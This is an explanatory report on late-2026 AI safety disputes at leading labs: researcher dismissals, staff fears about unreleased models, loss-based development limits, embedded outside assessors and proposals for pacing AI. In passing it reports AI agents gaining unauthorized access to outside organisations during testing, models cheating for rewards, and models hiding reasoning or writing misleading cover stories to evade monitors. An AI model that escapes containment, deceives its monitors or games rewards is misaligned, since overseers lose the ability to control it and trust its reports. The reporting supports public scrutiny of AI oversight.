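Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing. Google and Meta have reported similar incidents. OpenAI had the largest known number, about a dozen, according to the Times. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of the company, told the newspaper that the problem was partly specific to OpenAI, which he accused of very bad security and sloppy training, but that other companies were not much better. If four developers with separate staff and procedures all failed to keep their agents inside a test, the industry probably shared the mistake of treating tests as low-risk.

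The companies' release decisions differed more. In September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi thought this gave Anthropic a clear enough lead to hold back its next large models until the end of the year, unless a rival caught up. He wanted Anthropic to decide this quietly rather than promise it publicly, because an agreement between competitors could raise legal problems. Anthropic paused general releases of its most advanced models about two months later.

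### A resignation and three dismissals

Some researchers were worried about the whole industry's direction. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September. He said the leading labs were "gambling with our lives", according to an AFP report in The Standard, *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. He also warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His resignation suggests that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that his forecast is right. The forecast is also too broad to show what he thought of any particular decision at Anthropic.

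Three OpenAI researchers made similar statements that month while keeping their jobs. Mikita Balesni wrote on 10 September that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Tomek Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy" with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Jasmine Wang wrote that it was hard to overstate the danger of rushing towards AI that improves itself. She had joined nearly 1,400 people in petitioning the US government to slow AI development, and guessed that the signatories made up 8% to 10% of staff at the leading labs.

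About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed all three. It said on 1 October that they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. The Journal's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

On 8 October the three published a letter they had sent to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to admit outside safety auditors, to make sure people can still monitor its models' reasoning, and to let its researchers talk openly with other safety organisations. They also wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes a post in which Balesni claimed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

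OpenAI denied this the next day. Its research leaders wrote in a note that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" (reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, but did not say what the breach was.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face break-in, without explaining further. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni was working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning readable, and was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports both accounts.

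OpenAI's account has some support. All three researchers had criticised AI development in public for weeks, and Korbak had said that the company allowed such criticism. Employers often have legal and ethical reasons not to publish the details of a dismissal, even when those details would help their case. But the researchers were unusually important to efforts to let outsiders examine OpenAI's models, and they lost their jobs about a month after METR published its report. thezvi also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, who says that OpenAI used a pretext to dismiss him after he took security concerns to its board.

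Both sides could be partly right if the researchers broke a confidentiality rule while doing safety work they believed OpenAI wanted. The public evidence can't settle the dispute. It would help to know how OpenAI had treated similar breaches by employees who weren't critics, or to have an independent review of the investigation's findings.

Remaining staff have to guess what they may share outside the company. An employee who wants to show METR a worrying record knows that three colleagues lost their jobs after sharing information externally, and that OpenAI says other factors were involved. Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, the safest choice for that employee may be to say nothing. The letter therefore asked OpenAI for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. A research leader told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the letter's recommendations.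 thezvi pointed out that OpenAI would have said so whether or not it meant it, and said that an early test would be whether the rules were clear and reasonable.

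## Autumn 2026: the dispute over unreleased models and common limits

After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, employees at the leading labs kept talking to reporters anonymously. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026) reported for Axios, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest models. The article drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates.

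These sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold, and that staff found them difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The public had seen a little of what such models could do. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of mathematical proofs. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous* (2026), the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, the week before, and had built it with Claude. thezvi called it only a "claimed" proof.

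### What the staff disagreed about

Staff were divided between three options, each of which depends on a different guess about the next models:

| Option | What has to be true | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep training and fix the problem | Safety research can catch up with the models | Researchers have not yet found a way to control the most advanced ones |
| Keep the strongest models inside the company | Most of the danger comes from outside users | Most of the activity in July's break-in came from an internal model |
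| Stop training new models | Safety research won't catch up in time | Other developers may carry on |

One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", and that many current safety methods would then stop working. Someone could accept that forecast and still want to keep training if they expect better safety methods to be ready before such models are. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast safety research will progress.

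If the companies kept their strongest models internal, they could still sell products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Keeping the models internal would keep them away from criminals, but the developers would go on using them, including to build newer models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training. A few companies would also have the most capable AI to themselves. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes The Tennessee Holler, which asked why firms should keep power and funding for models they consider too dangerous to release.

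The sources gave two technical reasons for their alarm. More capable models are better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, and the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them.

OpenAI's own documents give the second claim some support. In the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released that month, OpenAI reported that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its chain of thought in some tests, and that it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. These results don't show how often the model evades monitors in ordinary use. thezvi expects chain-of-thought monitoring to have little value soon in the cases that matter most, though he concedes that monitors with access to both a model's reasoning and its actions can still catch some attempts at sabotage.

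### How far to trust two dozen unnamed people

Mills did not report how many sources favoured each option or which of the two companies they worked for, and some worked for neither. Jasmine Wang's guess about the petition to slow AI development implies that the leading labs employ roughly 15,000 people, so two dozen sources can't show how common a view is. Alarmed staff also have more reason to contact a reporter than contented ones.

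The article's claims have no dates or measurable outcomes, so nobody will be able to score them as forecasts. Greg Casar, a congressman from Texas, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly" from the employees. Public testimony would help, as it did after Challenger, because others could question the witnesses and compare their accounts with documents.

Several employees told Axios that executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared that they would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK notes that the Axios article includes no response from executives to the charge about profits. OpenAI's spokesperson said only that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and mentioned a delay to pretraining. Neither spokesperson, as quoted by Axios, disputed that the debates took place.

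Some people at the labs expressed similar worries under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, had written in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe".

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

Two days before the Axios article, OpenAI published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by log-perplexity, or loss. He describes pretraining as building a compressor. A compressor saves space by giving shorter codes to likelier tokens. A token the model gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, so a model that predicts text better can also store it in less space.

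Pachocki matched the losses of OpenAI's models with the abilities that appeared at each stage. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, if he used natural logarithms, as is usual. It can be read as the number of equally likely options for the next token.

| Loss on OpenAI's code | Perplexity | Bits per token | Abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 1.43 | Fluent conversation |
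| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 1.31 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Below 2.2 | Below 1.15 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 1.10 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 (forecast) | 2.0 | 0.98 to 1.01 | Unknown |

Nobody could have worked out the last column from the others. Loss is an average over a huge number of tokens, which makes it smooth enough to extrapolate, but an ability may depend on only a few of them. Suppose that one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in an argument, and that a new model gives the right step a probability of 50%, up from 1%. The average loss falls by only

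ln(50) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0004

which would be invisible in figures with two decimal places. The model would nevertheless have gone from almost never finding the step to finding it half the time.

OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. Because OpenAI had been giving its models such problems all along, it can be fairly confident that the change was sudden. It is less clear that pretraining alone caused the change, because the same pretrained model might have solved far fewer problems without chain-of-thought reasoning.

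Pachocki based the forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 on recent progress and gave no date for it. The forecast would also be hard to prove wrong, since he says that OpenAI may not be testing for the new abilities yet. The step from 0.76 to 0.69 is slightly smaller than the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but it could matter more if loss is approaching its floor. The table shows how much of the reducible loss (the part above the floor) each step removes, for three invented floors:

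| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.76 to 0.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 27% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 44% |

If the floor is 0.6, the next step would remove about twice as large a share as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 did. If the floor is zero, which Pachocki considers impossible, the two steps would remove almost equal shares.

### Whether pretraining had stalled

The figures also help to settle the argument of November 2024, when Ilya Sutskever said that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Loss on OpenAI's code has fallen by 0.15 since GPT-4, nearly twice the drop between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so anyone who took him to mean that pretraining was finished was wrong.

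Sutskever may still have described 2024 accurately. Pachocki points to a steep acceleration in 2026, which implies progress was slower before. Sutskever was also talking about scale, while Pachocki credits the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in both research and compute. How much of the improvement came from bigger training runs and how much from better methods can't be determined from the losses alone.

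Pachocki attributes a smaller part of the acceleration to automation, although AI has already made "meaningful design contributions" to the newest models. He thinks pretraining research could change as suddenly as mathematics did, because researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years. For example, the flaw that DeepMind found in OpenAI's scaling advice had gone uncorrected for two years. But Pachocki acknowledges that pretraining research relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Even a brilliant automated researcher would need compute to run them. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research, but not enough to make the full acceleration in pretraining safe.

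### A limit that staff can forecast

Pachocki proposes a limit on development that all the leading companies would share. They would measure it by perplexity and other indicators, and would promise not to cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. He also wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models, and to attack one another's safety cases by the time anyone first uses the models. Sam Altman called the essay the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, and thezvi described the release of the loss data as "an excellent sign".

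Most thresholds in safety frameworks concern what a model can do, which staff can test only once they have the model. They can predict its loss before training begins. Two colleagues who disagree about what a model with a loss of 0.69 could do might still agree that a planned run will reach 0.69. If the shared limit were a loss of 0.70, the company could decide whether to start the run without first settling their dispute. The choice of limit would still depend on the disputed forecast, and Pachocki did not propose a number.

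He acknowledges that companies would struggle to compare their losses, because they train on different data and use different tests. How they divide text into tokens also matters. Suppose two equally good models both have a total loss of 700 on the same file. A developer that splits the file into 1,000 tokens reports a loss of 0.70, while one that splits it into 800 longer tokens reports 0.875. If the limit were 0.80, only the first developer's model would have fallen below it. Developers could fix this problem by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead.

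Differences in training data are harder to deal with, because a company that trains on more code may predict OpenAI's code better without having a more capable model. A shared public test would leak into training data, and all the companies would have to trust whoever kept a secret one.

A developer could also stop at the limit and spend its compute on reinforcement learning, which OpenAI's o1 had shown can greatly improve a model. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends heavily on the "other measurements" that Pachocki wants alongside perplexity, and those would bring back some of the arguments about testing that a limit on loss avoids.

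Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, went further than Pachocki, who wanted to hold models back until monitoring improved. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something so far beyond their understanding. They would relax the limits as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

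According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its own future, and asked other leading developers to make the same commitment. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity can rank models, but it doesn't show how far they are above people, because a loss of 0.70 has no obvious human equivalent. InfoCom notes that OpenAI did not say how anyone would enforce the limits or what part governments would play.

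### What OpenAI's own staff must now show

OpenAI had already announced changes to its internal rules on 18 November. It would require a safety review before a model moved from research to employee use, and another before release. Staff would also have to provide stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training.

During research, when staff know least about a model, they rely mainly on containment. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests its containment by having its strongest models try to break out. As a model gains more access to the outside world, staff rely more on its alignment and on controls over what it can do. A mistaken belief that a model is well behaved would therefore do the most damage late in the process.

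Nobody had to argue that the internal model involved in July's break-in was safe, because OpenAI never meant to release it. A team that can't answer the reviewers' questions should now have to stop at its current stage, which would put the burden of proof on those who want to go ahead.

It is less clear how much they have to prove. In September OpenAI published early guidelines for safety cases, covering technical safeguards, working practices and the investigation of incidents. It admitted that safety cases for AI would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability. A safety case for a model at 0.69 would have to cover abilities that Pachocki himself can't name. A developer could hardly argue that the model lacks a particular dangerous ability, so it would have to argue that containment and monitoring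 would work whatever abilities the model turned out to have.

The reviewers also work for the company that wants to release the model. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, but did not promise that the group would review them all.

### Four outside assessors

OpenAI brought in some outsiders as well. On 16 November it announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The details here come mainly from the terms quoted by thezvi:

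| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; OpenAI has agreed only provisionally to a broader study of monitoring |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public findings on internal-only models |
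| Goodfire | Analysis of models' inner workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get access to material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

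Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he matched Anthropic's pledge to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report, quotes her asking readers to imagine being an employee who could discuss work only with approved colleagues.

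If an employee not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. An employee who thinks managers are ignoring a warning would therefore have to reveal this to the company before Apollo could hear the details. An outsider who could read Slack and talk to anyone might have connected the forbidden messages that one OpenAI team saw in May with July's outage.

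OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Its spokesperson added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. That may well be true, but access to a model mainly helps assessors answer questions about the model. thezvi objects that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR had also asked to study internal incidents, and OpenAI concedes that the agreed scope is narrower than METR's proposal.

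The three dismissed researchers regard the programme as a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls that during his last week at OpenAI, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. The researchers are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support their main complaint.

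OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California had just sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". If the case goes ahead, it may reveal internal messages that the assessors can't see.

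### Acting alone

Executives at both companies argued that one developer couldn't safely slow down alone. OpenAI said its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and that it had to make such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The nearly 1,400 people who called for slower development had petitioned the US government, which could slow all American developers at once.

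Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made the best-known version of the argument in September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He asked companies to admit embedded evaluators, and he asked democratic governments and industry to manage the pace of AI together. He also asked the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its controls on chip exports. Of these steps, Anthropic committed on its own only to admitting evaluators.

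Amodei (2026) added an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, a few hours before Altman and Brockman's proposal. He wants the law to require risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, and speed limits that prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. The law would also block the training or release of models past certain capability thresholds until safety had improved to match. Like Pachocki, he wants a limit that moves only as safety improves, but he wants the law to impose it.

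On the same day, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, he called this substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

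Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable until 14 days after training it. Amodei wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. A company that waited 90 days on its own could lose its whole lead. If all American developers had to wait, their order would stay the same, but they would still lose a quarter to a half of their lead over Chinese developers unless China agreed to something similar.

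Critics doubt that Anthropic has given up much. The company told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month, and it released two new models ten days before it listed its shares in November. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blogger points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. He accepts that the schedule changed, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He is suspicious of the 14-day rule because it exempts safety research and Anthropic decides what qualifies. He sees Anthropic's warnings as an old sales pitch in which a company calls its product dangerous and asks for regulation.

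Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that Monday despite the delay, though the blogger notes that index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the technology would bring great benefits. He believes developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He also argues that a leading company can pull its rivals towards safer practices, since job candidates and customers reward them, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. thezvi thinks the influence on rivals doesn't justify the faster pace, because Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while setting a standard of safety that he considers far too low. He adds that Amodei asserts, without arguing for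 it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Some of the employees who spoke to Axios disagree with that claim and want their companies to stop training new models now.
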